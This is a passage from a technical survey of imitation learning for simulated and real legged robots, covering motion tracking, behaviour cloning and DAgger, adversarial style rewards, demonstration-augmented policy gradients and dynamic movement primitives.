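KL measures how far the distribution of codes for a given setting, E(z | μ), is from a fixed distribution ρ(z) that contains no information about the physics. A larger β makes the code carry less information about the physics, which forces the policy to work over a wider range of conditions. The true parameters of the real robot are unknown, so the researchers tried different codes on it and used the return from each attempt to search for one that worked well.

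The real Laikago reproduced several of the dog's gaits as well as hops and turns. Peng and colleagues didn't have to design a new reward for each skill, but they had to choose the matching body points and the retargeting weights.

### When the robot cannot perform the reference

Motion capture starts with a movement that a real body performed, but an animator can draw a pose that respects every joint limit and would still make the robot fall over. Bora measured such a case with the 1.91 m simulated humanoid from the speed-tracking experiment. In the reference motion, the robot lifted one leg while its centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot.

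A body moving slowly on one leg can balance only if its centre of mass is above the sole of the supporting foot. This robot weighs 69.35 kg, so when its centre of mass is 0.21 m to the side of the foot, gravity tips it sideways with a torque of about 143 Nm. The foot cannot counter this torque because it can push on the floor but not pull on it.

Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration. Each affected the quantity it was meant to affect, but with exploration noise off, the robot never stood on one leg. This is because a policy with a large penalty for falling will produce the motion closest to the recording that it can perform without falling, which here meant keeping both feet on the ground. Changing the reward alters which achievable motion counts as closest, but doesn't expand the set of motions the robot can achieve.

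The repair was to the reference. Tilting the supporting leg sideways at the hip, with an opposite tilt at the ankle to keep the sole flat, moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 m per degree. The required tilt was therefore

0.21 / 0.0095 ≈ 22°.

A tilt of 20°, well within the joint's 27° limit, left an offset of only 0.02 m.

Bora recommends making this balance check at every key pose before writing any reward. The check applies only to slow movements, because a person walking or running is out of balance in this sense for part of every step. The next test is to play the reference through the joint controllers without a trained policy. If the robot makes and breaks contact with the ground in the intended order for at least part of the motion, the reference is a reasonable target.

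### Learning only a correction

Even with a possible reference, a policy normally has to discover the right joint commands by trial and error. Feeding the reference forward removes much of this search. Bora computed each joint's target angle as

q* = q₀ + 0.5a + r(t),

where q₀ is the standing pose, a is the policy's output and r(t) is the reference motion, written as an offset from the standing pose. Without r(t), an output of zero tells the robot to stand. With it, an output of zero tells the robot to follow the reference, so the policy only has to learn a correction, or residual. Random starts place the robot's body on the reference at the beginning of an episode, while feed-forward also centres its random exploration there.

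With the repaired leg lift, feed-forward alone kept the foot off the ground for the whole motion. A policy that had to discover the tilt from the reward moved the joint only 1 to 3° of the required 20°. This comparison covers one motion on one simulated robot, and it is between a played-back reference and a trained policy, so it doesn't measure how much feed-forward improves training.

Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, measured the effect of feed-forward on a simulated G1 learning 40 long clips. The robot still learned without feed-forward, but training took 23% more iterations to reach the target return, averaged over three runs. The final return was slightly lower, at 0.845 instead of 0.860.

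Chen's explanation is based on the shape of the tracking reward, exp(−e²/σ²) for an error e, which has the same form as ANYmal's speed-tracking term. The reward is steepest at e²/σ² = 0.5. At e²/σ² = 5 its slope is only 3.5% of that maximum, so a policy far from the reference gains almost no reward from a small improvement. In DeepMimic's score for hands and feet, the slope is steepest when one foot is 11 cm from its target and is nearly zero at 35 cm. A policy that starts near the reference avoids this flat region.

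The correction is still needed because, under PD control, a leg that carries weight sags below its target angle. To reach the recorded pose, the policy has to set a target beyond it. The policy must also respond to disturbances.

### From one clip to hundreds of hours

DeepMimic trained a separate policy for each skill, often over several days. Peng and colleagues also tried rewarding a character for matching whichever of several clips was closest. This worked for similar walks and turns, but with very different clips, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them.

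Later systems extended the method to whole libraries of motion and to real humanoids. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics* in 2026, reports that a real robot performed jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels. According to the news site Infobae, the researchers used about 2.5 hours of human motion and tested 30 sequences on a real G1 robot. They also asked 77 volunteers to compare the robot's walking and running under BeyondMimic and under the standard controller, and BeyondMimic looked more natural in 70.8% of comparisons. This is useful evidence because it measures naturalness directly, though only for two kinds of movement and against one alternative.

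A robot can exploit even a tracking reward. In *SuperMimic*, Liao and colleagues explain why BeyondMimic penalises contact between parts of the robot's own body. When the reference motion brings two parts close together, the robot can press them against each other. The contact steadies them against the random exploration in its actions, so they match the recorded velocities better and earn more reward.

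*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project, increased the scale much further. Its developers started with about 700 hours of motion capture and kept 611 after retargeting and filtering. Training with PPO took seven days on 128 graphics processors. The developers report success on 98.5% of clips of movement types absent from training, compared with 82.0% for BeyondMimic. They retrained BeyondMimic on many motions for this test but used a much smaller library, so the difference reflects the data as well as the method. A clip counted as a success if the heights of the robot's pelvis, hands and feet stayed within 25 cm of the reference, a generous limit.

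On a real G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 sequences, with one attempt at each. The average position error was 25.7 mm, close to the 22.3 mm in simulation, but the error at the feet was 53.7 mm, compared with 29.0 mm in simulation. A robot that must step on a narrow ledge would therefore need separate testing.

Luo and colleagues say more data helps because every frame supplies its own target. They contrast this with style rewards, which compare the agent's motion with the recordings in general and can become less informative as the library grows. However, Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *OmniXtreme* that tracking accuracy collapses as libraries become more diverse, especially for very fast motions on real robots. Both findings can be true if ordinary movements dominate the average. In *SuperMimic*, Liao and colleagues tested SONIC's released policy on 129,514 clips. It failed on only 179,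 but these included all 44 flips and all 22 side rolls.

SuperMimic replaces PPO with a faster way of improving the policy. It trains a neural network, called a world model, to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. Because the model is differentiable, the algorithm can calculate directly how a small change in each action would affect the reward over the next 32 decisions, or 0.64 seconds. PPO has to estimate this from many noisy attempts. A policy could in principle exploit errors in the world model, as others have exploited errors in simulators, but SuperMimic keeps updating the model with new data from the physics simulator.

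Liao and colleagues claim that SuperMimic passed SONIC's return after three hours on one graphics processor. At that point it failed on 25 of the 129,514 clips, and after 9.8 hours on two processors it failed on none. The comparison is their own and has several limits:

- Both systems had trained on these clips, so the test does not measure performance on new motions.
- SuperMimic trained on the 264 hours in the benchmark, while SONIC trained on 611.
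- The test used SuperMimic's definition of failure.
- The processors were different models.

A second experiment controls for most of these differences by giving SuperMimic and PPO the same 40 clips, reward and network sizes. SuperMimic reached a return of 0.82 in 1.2 hours on one processor, while PPO reached 0.72 in 18 hours on eight. The gain in speed is therefore credible, though its exact size compared with SONIC is uncertain. The SuperMimic policy also performed a skipping jump, a side roll and two flips on a real G1.

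Two later projects shortened the training on those 40 clips again. Chen reports an average of 3.4 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, report 0.86 minutes on four data-centre processors, excluding start-up and compilation, which take between 20 seconds and about three minutes. Neither project tested its policies on a real robot. With training this short, an engineer can correct a retargeting error and see the effect on the trained policy within the hour.

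### What the clips leave out

A reference motion gives the agent a target for each moment of the clip, but no example of what to do when the task calls for something else. Peng and colleagues tested this by training characters to hit targets placed at random, with and without each part of the reward:

| Task | Imitation and task rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
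| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

The characters trained only to imitate performed the kick or throw but usually missed the target, because their reward did not depend on aim. In the throwing task, the character trained only on the task hit the target most often, but it did so by running up to it with the ball. Adding imitation produced a proper throw but lowered the success rate. The designer has to balance imitation against task success when choosing the reward weights.

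For the walking robot, a clip of walking at 1 m/s doesn't show how to walk at 0.3 m/s or turn on the spot. One solution is to generate a new reference for each command. SONIC uses a planner, trained on the same recordings, to produce the next 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of motion from the requested speed, direction and style. The tracker then follows that motion. This extends what the robot can do, but the planner still depends on the range of movement in the recordings.

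An agent can fall when commands go outside that range, as SuperMimic's experiments show. Liao and colleagues trained one policy to follow speed commands by reproducing recorded motion, and another with a reward for matching the commanded speed. The policy trained to reproduce recordings fell in every trial of seven commands that combined walking with very fast turns, a combination almost absent from the library. The policy with the speed reward did not fall, and it followed 650 of the 672 commands more accurately than the other policy. Each result comes from one training run.

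DeepMimic's characters were never pushed during training, yet the runner withstood a forward push of 720 N for 0.2 seconds, enough to change the speed of a 45 kg body by 3.2 m/s. The character doing a backflip withstood only 100 N from the side. Peng and colleagues suspect that random exploration during training made the policies robust. If so, the characters learned to recover by practising movements close to those in the clip, which contained no recovery to copy. Each policy's phase also advances at a fixed rate, so a character that stumbles has to catch up with the recording instead of resuming where it left off.

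A policy that tracks motion well may still recover poorly from a push. Liao and colleagues compared two SuperMimic policies with similar tracking returns, one trained with a critic and one without. They pushed each simulated robot while it held a still pose. The robot whose policy was trained with a critic steadied itself within 2.4 seconds, even after a push that changed its speed by 4 m/s. The other robot kept stumbling after a push of 0.5 m/s and fell after one of 4 m/s. Without a critic, training counted only the rewards in the next 0.64 seconds, and the benefit of regaining balance often comes later than that.

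Terrain is another gap, since SONIC's filtering removed stair climbing and SuperMimic trained only on flat ground. Peng and colleagues, however, taught the simulated Atlas to climb irregular stairs using a clip of walking on level ground, a task reward and a map of the terrain. Atlas climbed them, but with an awkward gait, probably in part because the clip was a poor model for climbing.

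## Using demonstrations without copying them exactly

Other methods take something more general from recordings than a target pose for every moment, such as how the expert responds to each situation, what its movements have in common, or where to start searching for a solution. They give the agent more freedom to adapt, but they fail in ways that tracking exact poses doesn't.

### Copying the expert's actions

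Behaviour cloning is the simplest of these methods and needs no reward and no trial and error. The engineer records pairs of states and actions (s, a) from an expert, then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise Σ ln π_θ(a | s) over all recorded pairs.

This is the same kind of training that teaches a network to label photographs, but a policy's actions determine which states come next. If a cloned walking policy places a foot slightly wrong, the robot ends up in a posture that is missing from the training data because the expert never made that mistake. The network's next action is therefore likely to be worse.

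Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose an episode has T decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in states from the expert's own runs. Then the expected total cost satisfies

cost(policy) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε.

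An ANYmal episode has about 1,000 decisions. A cloned policy that makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions averages 0.1 mistakes per episode if its mistakes don't affect later decisions. The bound, however, allows an extra loss of 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100 decisions, a tenth of the episode. If the robot falls at its first mistake and every later decision counts as lost, it loses an average of 48 decisions per episode, which is of the same order as the bound. With 2,000 decisions per episode it loses 187, almost four times as many, because a longer episode gives it more chances to fall and more decisions to lose after a fall.

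The loss is much smaller if recovery is possible. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measure ε in the states that the policy itself visits. They also assume that one wrong action adds at most u to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In that case

cost(policy) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε.

The proof switches control from the expert to the policy one decision at a time. Each of the T switches changes a single action. That action is wrong with probability ε on average, and a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost, so the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can regain its balance within ten decisions, u is 10 and the extra cost in the example is at most 10 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 1.

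To benefit from this bound, the policy must be accurate in the states it visits, and the expert's recordings don't cover all of these. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues propose, collects the missing data:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
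4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies the smaller bound, up to a constant. Here ε is the lowest error that any single policy could achieve on all the states collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so for them the result is only a guide. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

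DAgger works best when the expert is a program that can supply actions for any number of states. A person can hardly specify 12 joint angles 50 times a second for a stumbling robot. An easier alternative is to disturb the expert during recording, so that the data include some corrections. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this for their simulated hand by adding random noise of up to 0.1 radians to the joint commands.

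The quadratic bound treats an action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between buttons better than a joint angle. For discrete choices, Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the training loss can remove the disadvantage of long episodes, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). For continuous actions, however, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine itself is stable. The instability comes from feedback between the machine and an imperfect policy. If this feedback enlarged a deviation by 5% at each decision, an error of 1 mm would grow to 13 cm within two seconds. Expert data that cover a wide enough range of states avoid the problem.

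### Rewarding a style

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, lets the agent practise in the simulator instead of only studying recordings. It trains a second network, the discriminator D, to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrations and not from the agent. The discriminator minimises

−E_demo[log D(s, a)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(s, a))],

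and the agent receives the reward

r = −log(1 − D(s, a)),

which rises as its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. The two networks train alternately. An agent that drifts away from the demonstrated states keeps losing reward until it returns, so training favours actions that correct the drift. Cloning includes no such pressure.

Motion capture records poses but not the motor commands behind them, so this version can't use it. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, removed the need for actions by giving the discriminator pairs of consecutive states (s, s′). They also combined the result with a task reward:

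r = 0.5 r_task + 0.5 r_style.

In adversarial motion priors (AMP), the task reward covers what the character should do, such as moving in a given direction, and the style reward covers how it should move.

The discriminator receives only certain features Φ of each state, measured relative to the character's own body. They are the velocity and rotation rate of the pelvis, the angle and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. Because these features contain nothing about the task, the same clips can serve many tasks without labels, and the policy needs no phase to keep it in step with a clip. The discriminator minimises

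E_demo[(D − 1)²] + E_agent[(D + 1)²] + (10/2) E_demo[‖∇D‖²],

where D is short for D(Φ(s), Φ(s′)). The first two terms pull the score towards 1 for recorded movements and towards −1 for the agent's. The last term, the gradient penalty, stops the score from changing sharply around the recorded movements. The style reward is

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²).

To see which behaviour earns this reward, suppose a small movement makes up a share p of the recordings and a share q of the agent's own motion. Without the gradient penalty, the loss for this movement is p(D − 1)² + q(D + 1)², which is smallest at D = (p − q)/(p + q).

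| How often the agent makes the movement | D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| almost never, though the recordings contain it | 1 | 1 |
| half as often as in the recordings | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| as often as in the recordings | 0 | 0.75 |
| twice as often | −0.33 | 0.56 |
| nine times as often | −0.8 | 0.19 |
| often, though the recordings don't contain it | −1 | 0 |

A perfect imitator therefore receives a reward of 0.75 per step, not 1. The reward also depends on how often the agent makes each movement, whereas a tracking reward depends only on the distance from the current target.

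In each round of training, the agent acts and the discriminator scores its movements. Both networks are then updated, using PPO for the policy. The discriminator trains on the agent's earlier movements as well as its latest ones, so that it doesn't overfit to the most recent batch. Peng and colleagues kept DeepMimic's random starts and, for most tasks, its early termination.

A simulated humanoid trained with AMP had to move in a given direction at speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, about seven minutes in total, it earned 90% of the highest possible task return. It walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 m/s and ran at 4.5 m/s, although nobody had labelled the clips or specified when to change gait. In another test, the humanoid learned to walk up to a target and punch it from clips that showed either walking or punching but never both.

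AMP usually follows a single clip less closely than tracking does. In a comparison on 20 clips, DeepMimic's tracking method came closer to the recording on 18. On a walk, the average error in joint position was 1.8 cm for tracking and 3.0 cm for AMP. On a backflip, it was 7.6 cm for tracking and 15.0 cm for AMP. This loss of accuracy hardly matters for a walking robot, and convenience matters more. Escontrela and colleagues argued in 2022 that a style reward can replace a complex hand-written reward.

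### How style rewards fail

With a large and varied library, an AMP policy often imitates only a few of the clips, even if others would suit the task better. If half the library is walking and half is running, an agent that only walks earns 0.56 per step for style by the calculation above, while running would earn close to 1. But the agent has to learn to run gradually, and a clumsy, half-learned run resembles nothing in the recordings and earns almost no style reward. Small changes towards running therefore reduce the reward, so the agent keeps walking.

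The same difficulty can arise with a single clip. Given a front flip to imitate, the AMP character shuffled forwards to avoid falling. Tracking methods can end an episode when the character strays too far from its target pose, but AMP cannot because it has no target pose. The choice of features matters too. When Peng and colleagues removed the velocity features, a character imitating a roll tended to hold one pose on the ground instead of rolling across it.

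A discriminator can also become too accurate. Early in training the agent mostly falls over, so its motion is easy to tell apart from the recordings. It may stay easy to tell apart if the recordings contain something the robot can't reproduce, such as a foot that slides because of poor retargeting. Once the discriminator separates the two sets perfectly, everything the agent does scores −1 and gets no reward. Slight improvements in its gait then don't increase the reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

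AMP uses a squared loss to reduce this problem, since the original logarithmic loss flattens out when the discriminator is confident. The gradient penalty mattered most in the tests. Without it, performance fluctuated during training and the finished motions had visible faults.

An engineer can detect an overpowering discriminator by plotting its average score separately for the recordings and for the agent. If the averages stay near 1 and −1 while the style reward stays near zero, a stronger gradient penalty, fewer discriminator updates or cleaner clips may help. The style reward alone is a poor measure of progress because the discriminator changes throughout training, so the same gait can earn different rewards at different times.

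Style can also conflict with the task. When Peng and colleagues trained the humanoid on walking clips alone, it never ran and missed the higher target speeds, and its task return fell from 0.90 to 0.46. With running clips alone, it couldn't move slowly enough, and the return was 0.63. In both cases the policy matched the style but did only part of the task. A larger task weight could make it sacrifice style instead. The better remedy is to add recordings of what the task requires. After Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up from the ground, the character could recover from falls and continue its task. It also learned to roll as it fell forwards, which none of the clips showed.

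### Making the style depend on the situation

Demonstrations cannot cover every stumble or staircase, so two projects from 2026 change the style target according to what is happening to the robot.

A robot that has just been pushed may need to throw out an arm or take a wide step to keep its balance, even though the clip it is imitating still shows ordinary walking. *Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a network on recordings of human walking, adapted to the Unitree G1, to predict the rest of the body's motion from the legs. The network takes in the last half second of hip, knee and foot motion, the body's velocity and the speed command. It predicts 17 joint angles for the waist and arms and eight measures of gait, such as step length and body height.

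The researchers then froze this predictor and used its output as a target during reinforcement learning. The upper-body reward is

exp(−(1/17) Σ_j (q_j − q̂_j)²/σ_j²),

where q_j is the actual angle of joint j, q̂_j is the predicted one and σ_j is a tolerance. Each gait measure has a similar term. The weight on all these terms is zero until the robot can balance, and then rises. If the robot stumbles, the targets change with its legs. The finished policy runs without the predictor.

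Nedelchev and colleagues compared this policy in simulation with one trained only on a task reward and with a tracker based on BeyondMimic's code. They measured the upper body's distance from held-out human recordings, after aligning the timing, and then repeated the trials with pushes.

| Training | Upper-body error | Falls when pushed | Time to regain the commanded speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.41 | 4.1% | about 0.9 s |
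| Predictive style matching | 0.31 | 4.4% | about 0.9 s |
| Tracking a clip | lowest of the three | 21.5% | 1.8 s |

The predicted targets made the upper body far more human-like with almost no increase in falls, whereas tracking a clip caused many more. The three policies shared the same training budget and schedule of pushes, so the comparison is fair. However, it covers only flat ground, and the tracker learned a separate policy for each recording, so a tracker trained on a large library might recover better. Nedelchev and colleagues leave a comparison with AMP to future work, and they report no fall rates for the real robot. In principle, an agent could also move its legs so that the predicted targets are easy to meet. The task reward and the gait terms limit this, but the researchers did not test for it.

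Terrain creates a similar conflict. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *T-GMP* (terrain-conditioned generative motion priors) that a style reward with one fixed set of recordings penalises the changes of posture that stairs and narrow beams require. Their method keeps AMP's loss and reward but gives the discriminator a map of the ground in front of the robot, so that it compares the robot's motion with human motion on similar ground.

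This requires motion recordings paired with terrain. Guo and colleagues recorded people on eight kinds of terrain, adapted the motion to a 1.66 m humanoid called Kuavo, and trained a separate AMP policy for each terrain to remove impossible details such as floating feet. These policies produced about 30 minutes of clean motion with matching ground maps. The researchers then trained a generative network on this data to produce short motion sequences for a given map, and used its output as the discriminator's examples. They also penalised the robot for bringing its toes too close to an obstacle or letting its soles hang over an edge.

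They then measured how often the simulated robot crossed seven kinds of terrain, and removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Training | 35 cm beam | Stairs down | Average of seven terrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only baseline | 79.7% | 85.6% | 89.3% |
| AMP | 86.7% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| T-GMP | 96.9% | 93.8% | 97.4% |
| T-GMP without the map in the discriminator | 81.4% | 82.4% | 91.7% |
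| T-GMP without the generative network | 78.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| T-GMP without the foot penalty | 94.1% | 85.9% | 95.4% |

AMP did slightly better on average than the task-only baseline, so its fixed style did less harm than argued. It was worse on only two terrains, by about three percentage points each. Matching the style to the terrain still helped, particularly on the beam, where the robot spread its arms for balance. On the stairs, the foot penalty mattered about as much as the style reward, so recordings don't remove the need for hand-written reward terms.

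T-GMP's motion was also the closest to the human recordings on every terrain, as measured by a statistical distance between sets of poses. It beat AMP by 0.127 to 0.095 on having a distinct style for each terrain, but this score is less useful because the version without the generative network scored 0.168, and Guo and colleagues describe that version's motion as an incoherent mixture. The real robot crossed the same kinds of terrain, but Guo and colleagues give no success rates for it.

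### Using demonstrations to find a solution

A style reward shapes how an agent performs a task that it can already learn. Demonstrations can also help when the agent never succeeds by chance. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a simulated hand with 24 joints using a sparse reward, given only for completing the task. With random exploration, the hand learned the pen task but never succeeded with the ball, the door or the hammer.

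They then recorded 25 successful demonstrations of each task. For the ball, door and hammer tasks, people controlled the hand in virtual reality with a sensor glove. The pen task was too difficult without a sense of touch, so they recorded its demonstrations from a policy already trained with a detailed reward.

Their method, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), begins with behaviour cloning. The cloned policies usually failed. The hammer policy, for instance, often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy along the direction

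Σ_agent ∇_θ ln π_θ(a | s) A(s, a) + Σ_demo ∇_θ ln π_θ(a | s) w_k.

The first sum is the usual policy gradient, in which A is the advantage of each action the agent took. The second continues the cloning with a weight that shrinks at each iteration k:

w_k = 0.1 × 0.95^k × (largest advantage in the agent's current data).

The extra term is useful because different parts of a demonstration matter at different times. A policy that can't yet hold a hammer gains little from seeing how to strike with it. If the demonstrations were used only for the initial cloning, that information would be lost by the time it was needed. The term's weight has to shrink because the agent may eventually outperform the demonstrator. It halves about every 14 iterations and falls to a tenth of its starting value by iteration 45, after which the term does very little to keep the policy close to the demonstrations.

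The table gives the simulated practice time needed to reach a 90% success rate. DAPG used the sparse reward, while reinforcement learning alone used a detailed, hand-written one.

| Task | DAPG | Reinforcement learning alone | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | 5.8 hours | 98 hours | 17 times |
| Hammer a nail | 6.1 hours | 50 hours | 8 times |
| Open a door | 4.7 hours | 16.2 hours | 3.5 times |
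| Turn a pen | 3.3 hours | 96 hours | 29 times |

Rajeswaran and colleagues claim a saving of up to 30 times, which matches the pen task, but that figure leaves out the training of the policy that supplied the demonstrations. The fairer estimate is 3.5 to 17 times, the range for tasks that people demonstrated. This is still a large saving, and the designer also avoids writing a detailed reward function with partial rewards that an agent could exploit, as the Lego-stacking arm did.

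The hand's movements also looked much more human than those learned from the detailed rewards, though the evidence is again video rather than a score. The researchers tested robustness directly by changing the mass and size of the ball after training, and the DAPG policy coped with a wider range than the policy trained on the detailed reward. When they varied the ball during training, reinforcement learning alone failed to learn in a comparable time, while DAPG succeeded and became even more robust.

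They attribute this to the robust strategies that people use. That is plausible, but the two policies also had different rewards, and the demonstrations contained added noise, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. None of the tests used a real hand.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using a very large number of demonstrations, rather than 25, could make reinforcement learning unnecessary. A simulated Unitree G1 had to walk to a bowl and pick it up, guided by cameras on its head and wrist. A scripted controller with full knowledge of the simulation produced up to 150,000 demonstrations, each in a different scene, equivalent to about 650 hours of robot time.

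Behaviour cloning succeeded in 40% of test scenes with 5,000 demonstrations and in 67% with 50,000. Tripling the number to 150,000 brought no gain. Reinforcement learning that started from the cloned policy and rewarded only a successful pick-up raised the success rate to 83%.

Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to information the policy lacked. The script worked through fixed phases (reach, descend, close, lift) and tracked the current phase internally. The policy received only the current images and joint readings, so it had to infer when to stop walking and start grasping. The cloned policy often reached for the bowl from too far away. More demonstrations from the same script could not supply the missing information, and neither could DAgger, because the script's actions would still depend on the hidden phase. The explanation fits where the improvement occurred, since reinforcement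 learning raised success only from 75% to 79% when the robot started next to the bowl. A policy with a short memory might have inferred the phase, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test one.

They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no critic. It runs eight attempts from an identical starting point, with different random noise in the actions, and compares each result R_i with the group:

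A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the algorithm discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

The quality of the starting policy mattered. When the same procedure started from the policy cloned on 5,000 demonstrations, it never got beyond 42% success. Rayyan and colleagues suggest that most groups failed completely and so gave the policy nothing to learn from. But if the policy had a 40% chance of success in every scene, fewer than 2% of groups would have eight identical results, so their explanation works only if the policy nearly always succeeds in some scenes and nearly always fails in others. A low starting success rate does not seem to be the whole obstacle either, because another policy, trained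 on 350,000 demonstrations with many kinds of object, also began near 40% and rose to 62%, although with twice as many groups per update and a slightly different network. The variety of the demonstrations may matter more than the starting policy's success rate.

Without any training on real data, the final policy picked up the bowl in 22 of 30 attempts (73.3%) on a real G1 in rooms it had never seen. The cloned policy succeeded in 17 of 30 (56.7%). With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but it is about the same size as in simulation. The simulated scores are probably slightly too high, since Rayyan and colleagues chose the best version of each policy using the same 100 scenes they used to calculate those scores.

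The policy sends commands for speed and body height to a walking controller from the SONIC project, and training does not change that controller. Training the policy to pick up objects more successfully therefore could not distort the robot's gait, but it also could not teach the robot to widen its stance for a longer reach or brace itself against a heavy object.

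## Restricting the agent to motion primitives

In FetchMan, the policy sends only a speed and a body height to a separate walking controller, so it controls where the robot goes but not how its legs move. Designers can restrict a policy to different degrees. Under a light restriction, the policy still controls every joint and only the meaning of its commands changes, while under a heavy one it can only select from a short list of ready-made movements.

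### Choosing what an action means

Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, compared four kinds of action: joint torques, target joint angles, target joint velocities and the activation of simulated muscles. They trained a two-legged figure, a raptor and a dog, all confined to a vertical plane, to imitate a reference gait. Each policy made 60 decisions a second. The table gives the average return for four of the seven motions, scaled so that 1 is the highest possible.

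| Motion | Torques | Target velocities | Target angles | Muscles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, walking | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Biped, running | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Raptor, running | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dog, bounding | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Target angles performed best or nearly best for every motion and usually gave the fastest learning. Torques did worst on the more complex bodies. The likely reason is that a torque stays fixed for the sixtieth of a second between decisions, whatever the leg runs into, whereas a PD controller keeps correcting. If a bump pushes a joint 0.1 radians off target and the stiffness is 50 Nm per radian, the controller adds 5 Nm in the opposite direction before the policy makes its next decision. Consistent with this explanation, the torque policies lost more performance than the others when Peng and van de Panne reduced the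 decision rate.

The scores measure similarity to the reference gait, not naturalness, and Peng and van de Panne thought the muscle policies moved most naturally. They also report that the torque-controlled dog jittered but coped surprisingly well with bumpy ground. They suspect that the jitter kept its trunk from staying on the ground long enough to count as a fall. The experiment covers only planar figures imitating a gait, but target angles have since become the usual choice for legged robots, including ANYmal.

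A change of coordinates can also remove useless actions. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, worked with the Minitaur, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics with two motors per leg. Many pairs of motor angles make parts of the robot collide, and these pairs are scattered among the usable ones. The policy therefore chose a swing s, which rotates the whole leg, and an extension e, which sets its length:

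motor 1 = e + s, motor 2 = e − s.

In these coordinates, a simple upper and lower limit on each number excludes the collisions and keeps most of the usable poses.

### Dynamic movement primitives

With target angles the policy can still send a joint anywhere at any moment. A dynamic movement primitive (DMP) instead generates a whole smooth movement towards a goal from a few numbers. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and Schaal published an early version in 2002, and *Neural Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2022) surveys later work that combines the idea with neural networks. For one joint, the standard equations are:

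τ ż = α(β(g − y) − z) + f(x)

τ ẏ = z

τ ẋ = −a x

Here y is the planned joint angle, z is its velocity multiplied by τ, and g is the goal angle. Doubling the constant τ makes the same movement take twice as long. The term αβ(g − y) acts as a spring that pulls the joint towards the goal, and −αz damps the motion. Setting β = α/4 makes the joint approach the goal as fast as it can without overshooting. The variable x acts as a clock that starts at 1 and decreases towards 0.

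The forcing term f gives the movement its shape:

f(x) = x (g − y₀) Σ ψ_i(x) w_i / Σ ψ_i(x)

The starting angle is y₀. Each ψ_i is a bump-shaped function that is large during one part of the movement. Training adjusts its weight w_i, which sets how hard the joint is pushed during that part.

The planned angle must end at g whatever the weights are. The fraction in f is a weighted average of the w_i, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and f is at most that weight times x|g − y₀|. Since x fades to zero, so does f. That leaves a damped spring, in which the effects of earlier pushes die out and the angle comes to rest only at y = g.

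As an example, take a knee that must bend from 0 to 1 radian (57°), with τ = 1 second, α = 20, β = 5, a = 5 and a single weight w = 100. The equations combine into

ÿ = 100(1 − y) − 20ẏ + 100e^(−5t),

and the solution is

y(t) = 1 + 4e^(−5t) − (5 + 30t)e^(−10t).

| Time | Angle with w = 0 | Angle with w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 s | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 s | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| 1.0 s | 1.00 | 1.03 |
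| 1.5 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The forcing term makes the knee bend to 1.23 radians on the way, which could lift the foot over a step, and the knee still finishes at 1. If the goal changes to 0.5, the whole path shrinks by half.

A policy that sets the weights and goals once per movement makes far fewer decisions than one that controls the joints directly. For 12 joints, each with ten weights and one goal, it chooses 132 numbers per movement. Direct control at 50 decisions a second would require 600 numbers for each second of movement.

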